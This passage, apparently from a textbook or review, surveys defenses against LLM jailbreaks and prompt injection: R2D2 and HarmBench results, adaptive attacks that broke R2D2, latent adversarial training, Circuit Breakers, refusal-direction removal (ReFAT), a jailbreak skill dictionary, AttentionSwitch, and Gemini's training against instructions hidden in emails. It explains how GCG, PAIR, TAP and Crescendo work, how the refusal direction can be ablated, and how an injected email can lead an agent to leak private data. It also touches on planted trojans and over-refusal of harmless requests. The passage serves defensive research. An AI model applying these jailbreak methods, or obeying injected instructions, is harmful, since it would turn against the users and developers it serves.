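The training attacks came from GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the token search that Nasr and colleagues costed. GCG appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and alters the string until the model is likely to comply. It measures progress by the probability that the model's reply opens with a phrase of agreement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GCG}}=-\log f_\theta(t\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the request with its suffix, *t* is the agreeing phrase, and *f* is the probability that a model with parameters θ answers *x* with *t*. The loss is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.1 when it is 90%. A reply that opens with agreement usually goes on to answer the request. GCG uses gradients to find promising changes, as projected gradient descent does on images, so the attacker needs the model's weights.

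Mazeika and colleagues chose GCG because they had found it the most effective attack on chatbots that are hard to jailbreak, such as Meta's Llama 2. But GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, generating eight new attacks for each of R2D2's 500 training updates would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. In 2023, Jain and colleagues had avoided this computation by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, but reported negative results.

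### A pool of attacks that persists

R2D2 avoids the cost by keeping its attacks and improving them a little at a time. The pool holds 180 test cases, each a prompt paired with an agreeing phrase. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight test cases at random from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the model on the improved test cases and on ordinary conversations.
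4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool (36 test cases) to keep the attacks varied.

The model changes little between updates, so a suffix from a few updates earlier is a good starting point for the next search. The run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. By simple division, each test case got about 40 search steps on average, far fewer than the 500 in the GCG run that Nasr and colleagues describe. R2D2 therefore trained on many partly optimized attacks instead of a few thoroughly optimized ones.

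The update in step 3 adds up three losses. Two of them apply to the attacks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)\big)\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\mathrm{refusal}}\mid x_i)$$

The "away" loss penalizes the model for giving the agreeing phrase a high probability. It is 2.3 when that probability is 90% and 0.01 when it is 1%. But a model could keep this loss low by answering with gibberish, so the "toward" loss trains it to give a fixed refusal. A model that refused every message would have low values for both losses, so the third loss trains it on ordinary conversations.

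Training started from the base version of Mistral 7B, a small 2023 model not yet trained as a chatbot. On MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, the finished chatbot scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the training preserved general performance. MT-Bench doesn't measure how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is the expected side effect of this kind of training.

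### Sixteen attacks

HarmBench, the benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues published with R2D2, contains 400 harmful text requests and 110 that come with an image. A second language model judges whether the chatbot tried to carry out the request. Its judgments matched human labels 93.2% of the time.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been the most robust models against it. HarmBench's results vary slightly with the requests included. The table gives success rates, in percent, on the 320 text requests reserved for testing. For comparison, it includes Zephyr 7B, which other developers built from the same base model without R2D2 training.

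| Attack | Zephyr 7B (without R2D2) | R2D2 | Share of successes removed | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GCG** | | | | |
| One suffix per request | 69.4 | 6.3 | 91% | 31.9 |
| One suffix for many requests | 62.1 | 5.2 | 92% | 21.1 |
| Suffixes tuned on Llama 2 and Vicuna models | 60.9 | 0.0 | 100% | 19.3 |
| **Other searches for a suffix** | | | | |
| PEZ | 62.0 | 2.8 | 95% | 1.8 |
| GBDA | 63.1 | 0.2 | 100% | 1.3 |
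| UAT | 61.9 | 0.0 | 100% | 4.4 |
| AutoPrompt | 59.7 | 5.0 | 92% | 16.6 |
| **Prompts based on human writing** | | | | |
| Plain request, no attack | 67.8 | 15.0 | 78% | 0.6 |
| Jailbreak templates from the web | 66.5 | 13.7 | 79% | 0.7 |
| AutoDAN (evolves such templates) | 75.6 | 17.2 | 77% | 0.0 |
| **Prompts by a language model** | | | | |
| Zero-Shot (writes without feedback) | 61.2 | 7.1 | 88% | 2.2 |
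| PAP (rewrites requests persuasively) | 32.4 | 24.8 | 23% | 2.7 |
| Stochastic Few-Shot (imitates its best earlier prompts) | 63.7 | 43.1 | 32% | 5.0 |
| PAIR (revises after each reply) | 59.1 | 47.8 | 19% | 9.4 |
| TAP-Transfer (reuses prompts tuned on GPT-4) | 70.2 | 54.9 | 22% | 7.8 |
| TAP (revises along several branches) | 67.8 | 61.9 | 9% | 9.1 |

R2D2 removed at least 91% of successes for every suffix search, including four not used in its training. It also removed most successes for the human templates, but a much smaller share for the attacks in which a language model revises its prompts. TAP's success rate fell from 67.8% to 61.9%, a drop of about 1.6 standard errors on 320 requests, which could be due to chance.

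All sixteen attacks send a single text message, so none of them gives the attacker a new ability. PAIR and TAP need less access than GCG because they only read the chatbot's replies. TAP-Transfer needs no access while it builds its prompts, yet it succeeded more than half the time. R2D2 therefore did best against attackers who have its weights and worst against some who only have a chat window.

R2D2 seems to have learned partly to react to the GCG suffix. Plain harmful requests succeeded against it 15.0% of the time, more than twice as often as requests with the suffix. Against Zephyr, the suffix made almost no difference (67.8% without it and 69.4% with it). Maple and colleagues suspected that some models in their benchmark had learned a similar reaction.

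Success rates behind these averages also varied widely between kinds of request. About a quarter of the requests ask for copyrighted text, and a strict check keeps the success rate on those low for every attack. On ordinary harmful requests, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, while TAP succeeded 78.6% of the time. Some requests come with a passage of background material that the chatbot has to use. On these, GCG succeeded 23.5% of the time and the plain request 50.6%, so R2D2's resistance was incomplete even against the attack it trained on.

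Mazeika and colleagues conclude that R2D2 improved robustness against every attack, but less so against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot. They suggest that training may need several diverse attacks to give robustness that generalizes. Their results fit this suggestion but don't test it, since they didn't train a chatbot on a mixture of attacks. Such mixtures had only partly helped image classifiers. Circuit Breakers takes a different approach and targets what happens inside the model when it produces harmful text, instead of adding more attacks.

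### The missing control

The comparison with Zephyr probably overstates what the GCG search contributed. Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers, so it complied with about two-thirds of plain harmful requests. R2D2 was trained to imitate a refusal as well as to resist the search's attacks. Some of its gain may come from learning to refuse, which training on plain harmful requests might have taught it with far less computation.

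Unlike R2D2, Zephyr also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), a training stage that pushes a model toward answers raters prefer. In small models, this stage can weaken refusals. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models with at most 5 billion parameters in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* A version of MiniCPM 2B trained with DPO complied with 45.7% of plain harmful requests, compared with 18.6% for the version without it.

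Mistral's own chat version of the 7B model, also in the benchmark, gives a rough idea of what a better control might show. It had no specific safety training, but it refused more plain requests than Zephyr did. TAP succeeded against it 62.8% of the time and PAIR 53.4%, so R2D2's advantage was less than one point on TAP and less than six on PAIR. Its advantage on GCG was much larger, with the attack succeeding 6.3% of the time against R2D2 and 69.1% against Mistral's model.

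Meta trained Llama 2 7B Chat over several rounds on the results of attacks people made by hand, and it resisted a wider range of attacks than R2D2. R2D2 did better on six of the seven suffix searches, but Llama 2 did better on the seventh and on all nine other rows of the table, usually by a wide margin. This shows that a chatbot of the same size could resist PAIR and TAP far better than R2D2 did. It doesn't prove that human attacks make better training data, because the two chatbots have different base models, data and budgets.

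### An attack fitted to R2D2

Most of HarmBench's attacks search against the model they are testing, but nobody had adapted the methods to R2D2. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) did so a few months later in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They used 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest possible harmfulness score.

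Their general-purpose prompt succeeded against R2D2 8% of the time, and adding a suffix found by random search instead of gradients raised this only to 12%. This suggests that R2D2's resistance to suffixes is more than gradient masking, where a gradient search gets stuck. The evidence is limited, however, because the random search also tried to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, which R2D2's training had specifically made less likely.

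They then reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one prompt structure, a request followed by a suffix, so they wrote a prompt with a different structure that included an example of the unwanted behavior. It succeeded 90% of the time without any search and 100% with random search. The highest success rate Mazeika and colleagues had reported against R2D2 was 61%, for the TAP attack, though they used different requests and a different judge.

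Part of this result is specific to R2D2. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that R2D2 was unusually sensitive to examples in the prompt, and that the same prompt worked less well on other models, such as Llama 2 Chat. Another chatbot trained against GCG might not be as sensitive to examples.

The attackers' method also applies to other defenses. They knew which attacks the training had used, so they looked for a prompt unlike those attacks. When a developer trains against one search, anyone who knows or guesses which search it was can try the same method.

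The 100% success rate doesn't show that R2D2 was less secure than other chatbots of its time, because Andriushchenko and colleagues also reached 100% on Llama 2 Chat. But Llama 2 Chat took more work to break. The general-purpose prompt never worked on the 7B version. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and reaching 100% required starting each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. A fixed prompt worked on R2D2 for nine requests out of ten, although this comparison leaves out the time the researchers spent designing that prompt.

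### The same recipe with a different attack

Wang and colleagues applied the R2D2 method to three small chatbots, with between 500 million and 4 billion parameters, that had been easy to jailbreak. They replaced GCG with the attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which combines a long prompt in ordinary language with a suffix found by random search. Because they started with existing chatbots, they could compare each one before and after the training, which avoids much of the problem with the Zephyr comparison.

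Average success over twelve attacks fell from 58% to 10%. The attack used in training stopped working, and AutoDAN and four of the suffix searches almost never succeeded. PAIR's success rate fell from 81% to 21% and PAP's from 50% to 19% (the earlier figures average the three chatbots' original results). Both remained a threat, but PAIR's success rate fell by about three-quarters, compared with a fifth against the original R2D2.

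The most likely reason is that the training attack was closer to PAIR. GCG adds noise after a request, while the newer attack surrounds the request with fluent instructions, so the chatbots were trained to refuse requests in ordinary prose. The experiments also used different models and requests, and Wang and colleagues used only 70 requests, so the choice of attack may not explain the whole difference.

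The training hardly changed the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that begins with a harmless conversation and steers it toward the forbidden subject over several turns. Crescendo had succeeded about 43% of the time before the training. It is the only one of the twelve attacks that uses more than one message, which makes it a new threat model for a chatbot trained on single prompts.

The problem may be worse in larger chatbots. Before any of this training, the 59 small models tended to be more vulnerable to Crescendo the higher they scored on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (rank correlation 0.54). Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models often lose track of the conversation before the attack can work.

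## Training meant to cover jailbreaks not yet seen

Developers can't list every jailbreak users will invent, so several research groups have looked for what jailbreaks have in common and trained against it. Some trained on the model's internal states, where very different prompts may have similar effects. Others broke known attacks into reusable parts. Their results are the best evidence that robustness can extend beyond the attacks used in training.

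How much each result proves depends on the test. An attack can be new to the model but familiar to the researchers who designed the defense. The tests also differ in whether anyone searched for attacks against the defended model and whether anyone counted its refusals of harmless requests.

### Attacking the activations

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. Early activations stay close to the pixels or words, while later ones tend to represent more abstract properties. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations instead of the input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into a first part, *f*, which ends at a chosen layer, and a second part, *g*, which turns that layer's activations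 into an answer. They then train with

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This formula differs from ordinary adversarial training only in adding δ to the activations, *f*(*x*) + δ, instead of to the input, *f*(*x* + δ). Projected gradient descent finds the worst δ, as it does for images. This also works for language models because activations, unlike words, can change by small amounts.

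This might help against unseen attacks because different attacks may disturb the same activations. Suppose fog and a pattern of stripes both make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. The altered pixels have little in common, but both changes might weaken the few activations that represent the shape of the ears. A network that has learned to cope with weaker ear activations would then resist both attacks without training on either.

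If the training worked perfectly, it would cover every input whose activations lie within ε of a training example's. It would also cover shifts that no real input can produce, so the attacker in training is in one respect stronger than any real one. But an unfamiliar attack may move the activations further than ε, and Dai and colleagues' variation measures this risk. Casper and colleagues say that the size of an activation perturbation is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it.

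### Latent training against held-out attacks

Latent training's clearest gain was on images. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different limits ε and saved each at several points in training. They measured every saved version's accuracy on unaltered images and under eighteen attacks from a later version of ImageNet-UA, leaving out the two attacks closest to those used in training. Latent training produced all the best trade-offs between the two accuracies. Measured by the area under the curve of these trade-offs, its improvement was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training.

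Most of the versions that Casper and colleagues trained on pixel attacks became less robust to the eighteen attacks than the network was before this training. This looks worse than the results of Kang and colleagues, who found that pixel training gave some protection against unforeseen attacks. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, because some of their pixel-trained versions also improved.

On text, latent training's improvement was only 1.1% greater than that of a method that perturbs the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the network's input. Both methods were tested on a classifier trained to recognize descriptions of people being injured, using attacks that people had written for an earlier project. The test was static, since those writers had never worked against the defended classifier.

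The researchers planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model produce a set output, in Llama 2 7B Chat and then tried to remove them by further training on ordinary data. Latent training removed them better than embedding training with one dataset and worse with another. In some settings, both methods entrenched the triggers instead.

The way Casper and colleagues chose layers also weakens the evidence somewhat. They tried several and kept the ones that performed best on clean and attacked inputs. If the attacked inputs included the held-out attacks, then the held-out attacks influenced the design.

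### Giving the attacker a target

The attacker in these experiments only tries to make the model's error large. That suits a classifier, but a chatbot that gives a nonsensical answer to a harmful request has done no harm. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore use targeted attacks. Each training prompt *x* comes with a harmless answer *y* and a harmful answer ỹ. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the model then learns to give the harmless one anyway:

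$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)\qquad \min_\theta\ L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

Casper and colleagues had not tested jailbreaks. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports jailbreak tests on a Llama 3 8B chatbot that had been given targeted latent training. GCG's success rate fell from 27.1% on the original chatbot to 9.1% on the trained one. The success rate of PAIR, in which a language model revises its prompts after each reply, fell from 29.9% to 20.7%. The training used neither attack.

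The chatbot answered 98.0% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 97.2% before, so this robustness did not come from refusing more of them. However, PAIR's successes fell by only about a third, while GCG's fell by two-thirds. R2D2 had the same weakness to fluent prompts like PAIR's, but more severely, although it was trained on GCG and this chatbot was not.

### Circuit Breakers

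Latent training still teaches the model to answer a harmful request with a refusal. Circuit Breakers instead tries to stop the model from producing harmful text even when a jailbreak has prevented the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use two sets of training data. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations. The training method, representation rerouting, compares the activations *h* of the model in training with the activations *h*₀ of a frozen copy of the original:

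$$L=c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),\,h(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\|h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\|_2$$

*x*ₛ comes from the circuit breaker set and *x*ᵣ from the retain set. The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The first term pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, and the second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. The weight *c*ₛ falls during training while *c*ᵣ rises. When a jailbreak gets the trained model to start a harmful answer, the model's activations become unrelated to the original ones and the text usually becomes incoherent.

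This training doesn't require generating any jailbreaks. The argument for its broad coverage is that any jailbreak has to end in harmful text, and the model can't write harmful text without the activations that represent it. After this training, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 8B and from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral 7B.

Zou and colleagues also trained a detector on the same two datasets. It leaves the model unchanged, monitors its activations for signs of harmful content and halts the answer when it finds them. Two versions of the detector reduced GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B to 11.6% and 9.1%. This suggests that a detector can recognize the activations for harmful text across attacks, though rerouting those activations worked better.

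The training data for Circuit Breakers limits the defense by subject rather than by attack method. Zou and colleagues found that the composition of the circuit breaker set influences which harmful inputs trigger the defense, so harmful text on a subject missing from that set may not activate it. Similarly, the retain set protects ordinary conversations only to the extent that they resemble the ones it contains. GCG was already well known when it was used to test the defense, and Nasr and colleagues later broke Circuit Breakers with attacks tailored to it.

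### Removing the refusal direction

ReFAT, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, starts from a discovery that Arditi and others published in 2024. In many chatbots, a single direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses. To find it, Yu and colleagues average the activations at the last token of 500 harmful requests and subtract the average for 500 harmless ones. Anyone with access to the model's internals can then remove the direction from a harmful request:

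$$h'(x)=h(x)-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h(x)+\bar r_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here *r̂* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The second term removes the activations' component along that direction, and the third adds back the average component for harmless requests. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 5 and 2, the refusal direction ran along the first, and harmless requests averaged 1 there. The operation would change the first activation to 1 and leave the second at 2. The model would then process the request as though it were harmless.

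Yu and colleagues examined GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves human-written templates) and a fixed set of human templates. In three chatbots, successful prompts from all of these attacks moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. They then reran the successful prompts with the activations' component along the refusal direction reset to its average for the plain harmful requests, and nearly all the attacks stopped working. This result shows that these jailbreaks depended on suppressing the refusal signal, which the similarity of directions alone does not show.

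They also argue that removing the direction approximates the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations. Their evidence is a comparison with 99 random directions for each prompt. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually has very little effect, so having more effect than 99 of them doesn't show that a direction is close to the worst.

ReFAT builds the removal into training:

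1. Every four updates, recompute the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. For about half of the harmful training requests, remove the direction in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers.
3. Train the model to refuse these requests anyway, along with the unaltered ones.
4. Train it to give helpful answers to ordinary requests, with nothing removed.

The model has to learn to recognize harm from other signs. Training doesn't require a search for a perturbation, so an update takes 1.5 forward passes on average, compared with 2,566 for R2D2.

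Yu and colleagues tested this on 400 harmful requests. The table gives success rates in percent for Mistral 7B. Plain refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT but removes nothing. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the word embeddings to make a harmful answer more likely. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the chatbot answered.

| Training of Mistral 7B | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Refusal direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
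|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Plain refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 88.4 |
| R2D2 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 | 80.0 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 | 83.6 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 88.4 |

Plain refusal training, the control that the original R2D2 experiment lacked, cut PAIR's success rate from 69.7% to 43.4%. R2D2 lowered it only four points further, so most of R2D2's protection against PAIR probably came from learning to refuse. R2D2's search for GCG attacks clearly helped against GCG, but the R2D2 model also refused harmless requests most often.

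ReFAT cut PAIR's success rate to half of what it was under plain refusal training, and models trained with it answered as many harmless requests. On Llama 3 8B, ReFAT reduced GCG's success rate from 27.1% to 13.3% and PAIR's from 29.9% to 11.5%, while plain refusal training reduced neither.

So ReFAT's protection extended to attack families that were missing from its training data. But Yu and colleagues had analyzed the four jailbreak methods in the table to develop ReFAT, and the fifth test removes the same direction that the training removed. A jailbreak that works without suppressing the refusal signal would be a harder test. GCG and PAIR do search for prompts that work on the chatbot under attack, but neither exploits how ReFAT works.

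The test of how often the models refuse harmless requests has a similar weakness. Its 100 requests came from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the training data included 150 other examples from XSTest. The plain refusal training used those examples too, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but both methods' rates may look better than they would on another collection.

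Some GCG attacks still succeed against the ReFAT-trained Llama. These attacks often pushed it into answering in another language or in heavy slang, whereas the requests used to compute the refusal direction were in standard English. Yu and colleagues suggest using more varied ones.

Attackers can also target the refusal direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied the untargeted latent training of Casper and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat. Refusal became more concentrated, although they had expected the perturbations to spread it over many directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model.

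They then removed the refusal direction and counted how often each model still refused 520 harmful requests. With each model's own direction removed, the latent-trained model refused 16.9% of them, the original 20.4%, and a model trained on perturbed embeddings 38.1%. The gap between the first two is within the margin of error, so latent training gave no protection against this attack and may have weakened the model. It did make the model more robust to refusal directions computed from the other models. The attack requires changing the model's internals, which a user in a chat window can't do.

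### A dictionary of jailbreak skills

The methods so far depend on activations, which are hard to interpret. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) look instead for what the attacks themselves have in common. They propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. A skill is a reusable tactic, such as presenting a request as academic work. Both PAP, which rewrites requests persuasively, and AutoDAN-Turbo, a separate automated attack, use this tactic.

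According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, the researchers used an automated pipeline to extract 16,901 skills from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. Many of these skills were near-duplicates, so they compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, or primitives, and had language models write a readable description of each. The textbook way to build such a dictionary represents every skill as a list of numbers *s* and solves

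$$\min_{D,\,a}\ \sum_i \|s_i-Da_i\|_2^2+\lambda\|a_i\|_1$$

The columns of *D* are the primitives, and *a*ᵢ gives the weight of each primitive in skill *i*. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes nonzero weights, so each skill becomes a mixture of only a few primitives.

Dabas and colleagues tested the idea on unseen attacks by building the dictionary from attacks published before August 15, 2024, and using it to reconstruct skills from attacks published afterward. On average, five to seven primitives were enough to reconstruct a skill. As they added more of the earlier attacks, their score for how well the dictionary explained new skills rose, then leveled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, presumably out of 5. They interpret the plateau as a sign that newer attacks contain less and less that is new.

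A cutoff date is a better safeguard than most tests in this field have, because it fixes what counts as unseen before anyone looks at the results. But the researchers published in 2025 and could have known all the later attacks while designing the method. The test period is also only about three months long, and a new kind of attack might not appear in that time.

The larger question is whether a model that has learned the primitives can also resist new combinations of them. Choosing five primitives out of 397 gives about 80 billion combinations, even ignoring their weights and order. Even if every future jailbreak recombined old skills, a model could still meet one unlike any mixture in its training. The Go programs, which kept losing to new variations on one pattern, are a reason for caution. A good reconstruction may also reflect how flexible the descriptions are. If they fitted ordinary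 persuasive writing equally well, the fit would show little about attacks.

ASCoT (Adversarial Skill Compositional Training) tries to cover combinations of the primitives in the dictionary. It turns a plain harmful request into a disguised one that combines several primitives, then adds the result to the training data. One example on the project page combines a request for executable code with a story that invokes authority. The training set therefore contains mixtures that no published attack has used.

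Dabas and colleagues report that this training made Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including jailbreaks that take several turns, while keeping refusals of harmless requests low. They also report that the ASCoT-trained chatbot did better than OpenAI's o4-mini against most attack families, with a similar rate of unnecessary refusals. The multi-turn result is the most interesting because Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, still worked almost as well after Wang and colleagues trained small chatbots on single messages. Steering a conversation toward a forbidden subject may take much the same skills as disguising a single request.

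The experiments also indicate that covering more skills helps more than adding more data, and that training on deeper combinations helps against more complex attacks. But the attacks came from papers that predate ASCoT, so none were designed to defeat it. An attacker who had read the dictionary could look for a tactic it lacks.

### Fifteen harmful requests

The narrowest training data comes from Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), who needed no jailbreaks at all in one version of *AttentionSwitch*. Their method leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged and adjusts its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. It selects 20% of the heads and multiplies each one's output by a factor

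$$\alpha=\exp\!\Big[\lambda\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{q^{\top}w}{\sqrt d}+b\Big)\Big],\qquad \lambda=\log 5$$

The vector *q* (normalized, with *d* entries) is the head's query, the numbers it uses at the current position to look up information. Training sets *w* and *b*. Because the hyperbolic tangent stays between −1 and 1, the factor stays between one-fifth and 5, so the method can greatly weaken or strengthen a head, depending on the prompt. The method makes the chatbot itself refuse, whereas an ordinary detector would classify the request and block it.

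The smallest training set has 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The target answers are the chatbot's own refusals for the harmful prompts and its earlier answers for the harmless ones. Training takes about a minute on average. Obidov and colleagues tested five chatbots, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on nine kinds of harmful prompt: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, PAIR and six suffix searches. The table gives averages over the five chatbots, in percent.

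| Harmful training prompts | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 |
| Plain requests only | 96.4 | 98.5 | 10.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3 | 97.0 | 11.1 |
| GCG only | 97.2 | 98.0 | 11.4 |
| Five of each | 96.6 | 97.7 | 10.1 |

Training on fifteen plain requests raised the chatbots' rejection rate from 71.2% to 96.44%. These figures include plain requests, the kind used in training. On the other eight kinds alone, the rate rose from 68.8% to 96.1%. This removed almost nine-tenths of the successful attacks, a large effect for so little data.

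The chatbots probably needed little data because they could already recognize harm. Before the training, they refused about 90% of the plain requests. Fifteen examples couldn't have taught them what a dangerous request looks like, but they could strengthen a refusal that jailbreaks had been suppressing. This explanation, which is similar to the one Yu and colleagues give for ReFAT, suggests that the method would do much less for a model with no safety training.

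Ordinary fine-tuning did nearly as well as AttentionSwitch in the first column, so the other columns matter. After ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples, the chatbots rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts but answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests. AttentionSwitch made them only slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, though these refusals increased with more training data. With 120 examples, they refused 13.0% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

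Chatbots trained only on GCG rejected 92.3% of PAIR prompts, but PAIR had remained a serious threat to R2D2. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Mazeika and colleagues ran PAIR against R2D2 itself, while the PAIR prompts in this test were apparently tuned on the undefended chatbots. That seems likely since the undefended chatbots' rejection rates match those in a separate test with adaptive attacks.

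In that adaptive test, Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended chatbots. The next table gives the attacks' average success rates, in percent, against the version trained only on plain requests.

| Attack | Undefended chatbot | Defended, stored prompts | Defended, new search against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| PAIR | 51.1 | 6.2 | 18.5 |

When GCG and PAIR searched for new prompts against the defended chatbot, GCG succeeded more than twice as often as it had with stored prompts, and PAIR three times as often. Both attacks still succeeded nearly two-thirds less often than before the defense, although the training had included no jailbreaks. These figures are averages, and results varied widely. On DeepSeek 7B, the new GCG search succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 41.7% before the defense.

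These attacks are general methods aimed at a new target, and Obidov and colleagues knew both methods from the start. None of the nine kinds of prompt spans several turns, and no attack in the test was designed with the scaling of the attention heads in mind.

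## Gemini trained against instructions hidden in data

In the chatbot experiments, the attacker was the user, and the developer wanted the model to refuse. An AI agent, which is a model that can use tools such as an email program or a web browser, can also be attacked by people who never talk to it. Suppose a user asks Google's Gemini to summarize the day's emails, and Gemini calls a tool that returns them as text. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send the user's private details to an outside address. Gemini reads that instruction in the same stream of text as everything else, and may summarize it or obey it.

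In a prompt injection like this one, the attacker controls one piece of the data but not the user's request or the developer's instructions. Calendars are exposed in the same way, because other people can send invitations. An agent that stops whenever an email looks suspicious defeats the attack but leaves the user without a summary. The agent has to ignore the attacker's instructions and still finish the user's task.

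### Building the training set

Google DeepMind's researchers described how they trained Gemini 2.5 to do this in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated varied, realistic scenarios in which a user asks for something and the model calls tools to do it.
2. They ran automated attackers on these scenarios to find injections that made the model give away sensitive information.
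3. They paired each attacked scenario with a corrected response, which carries out the user's request and ignores the injection.

They then fine-tuned Gemini on the result. This is the kind of adversarial training that chatbot developers use, but with helpful answers instead of refusals.

The researchers trained Gemini with email tools but not calendar tools, so they could test whether it had learned to ignore strangers' instructions in general or only those in emails. They used the same algorithms to generate attacks for training and testing, so the calendar attacks were fairly similar to the ones Gemini had trained on. The attacker still planted text in data that the model read, but the text arrived through a different tool.

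### The stored attacks

The first test was static and used 1,799 prompts built against Gemini 2.0, the previous generation. They succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The prompts involved five tools, none of which had been in the training data. On this evidence, the training carried over well to unfamiliar tools.

With so many prompts, chance is a small concern, but the way the prompts were made is a larger one. Attacks built against one model usually work less well on another, even if the second model hasn't been hardened. Bartolo and colleagues saw this even when the second model was the same BERT retrained from a different random start, and Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in far more than that. Some of the 74-point fall probably comes from the change of model, and the static test can't be used to measure how much.

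### Attackers that search again

The second test was adaptive, meaning that the attackers searched for new injections against each model separately. The table shows success rates, in percent, for two of the attackers. The first uses a language model to write injections and was the strongest attacker of that type. The second searches by trying random tokens. All the figures are for the Flash versions of Gemini, which are smaller and faster than the Pro versions.

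| Attacker | Task | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Email (in training) | 99.8 | 53.6 | 46% |
| Language model | Calendar (held out) | 100 | 94.6 | 5% |
| Random-token search | Email (in training) | 74.8 | 4.2 | 94% |
| Random-token search | Calendar (held out) | 98.6 | 0 | 100% |

Against the language-model attacker, the training roughly halved attack success on email and did almost nothing on the calendar. Against the random-token search, it worked at least as well on the calendar as on email. So the new tool, the calendar, weakened the defense only against the attacker that could write fluent text.

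One possible reason is that random tokens look like noise in both an email and a calendar entry, so a model that has learned to ignore them can do so anywhere. R2D2 seems to have learned something similar, and it still failed against fluent prompts. A well-written instruction in a calendar entry doesn't look strange, so to resist it the model has to track where the instruction came from. Gemini 2.5 seems to have learned to do that only partly for email and hardly at all for calendars.

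The random search's 0% success rate may also make the defense look stronger than it is, because the search may have got stuck, as gradient searches did against the MNIST classifiers. Working injections do exist, since the language-model attacker succeeded 94.6% of the time on the same task.

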